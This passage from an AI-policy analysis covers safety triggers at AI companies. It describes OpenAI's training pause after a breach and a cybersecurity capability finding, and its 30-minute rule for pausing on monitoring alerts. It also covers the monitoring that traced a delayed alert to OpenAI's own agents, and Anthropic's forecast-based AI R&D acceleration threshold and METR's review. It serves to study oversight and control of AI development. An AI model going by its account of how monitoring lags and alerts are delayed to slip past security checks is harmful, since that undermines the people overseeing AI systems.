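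Both the breach and a capability threshold contributed to the slowdown. OpenAI had separately found that Astra, an unreleased model that did not take part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that level. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The public record does not show how much the breach, as a precursor, would have slowed development on its own.

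OpenAI also adopted its own precursor trigger. If its monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule rightly makes staff justify continuing rather than pausing, because a mistaken pause does far less harm than a missed attack. But it shortens only the delay after an alert. In July, the first 11 days of delay came before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents, so the wider monitoring introduced alongside the trigger matters at least as much. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

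California's attorney general opened an investigation, and the state sued OpenAI in November. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Acting on a forecast

Some dangers leave little time to react once they become observable. AI that speeds up AI research could be one, because new abilities might appear faster than companies can test for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore has a threshold that the company can meet based only on what it expects.

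The policy gives two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which requires that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest the company has recorded without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

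If the rate of progress doubles, two years of progress happen in one. If models normally become the equivalent of 9 times larger in a year, counting both computing power and better methods, they would become 81 times larger at the doubled rate. A company that needed a year of data to confirm the change would have made the extra year's progress before it acted.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a document from the day before said, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The two statements are compatible, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

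Anthropic's record supports using a forecast here. In an earlier version of the filing, the company admitted that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. The observed figures were also too close to the threshold to show clearly whether it had been crossed. METR calculated from Anthropic's private risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. A trigger that required a clear result could easily have come too late.

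The drawback of acting earlier is that outsiders can hardly check the decision. Anyone with access to the records can count incidents, but a forecast depends on assumptions that its author may prefer to keep private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A company could also avoid meeting a threshold based on a forecast by making a more modest forecast.

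Anthropic had less reason to do that because meeting the threshold does not oblige it to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause if a model's abilities far outstripped safety research. It now plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically and produce risk reports with outside review. These steps are useful and a false alarm would waste little, so a forecast is enough reason to take them. A forecast that could halt training would need much stronger evidence, and Anthropic's filing does not state which models it expects to speed up research, by how much or when.
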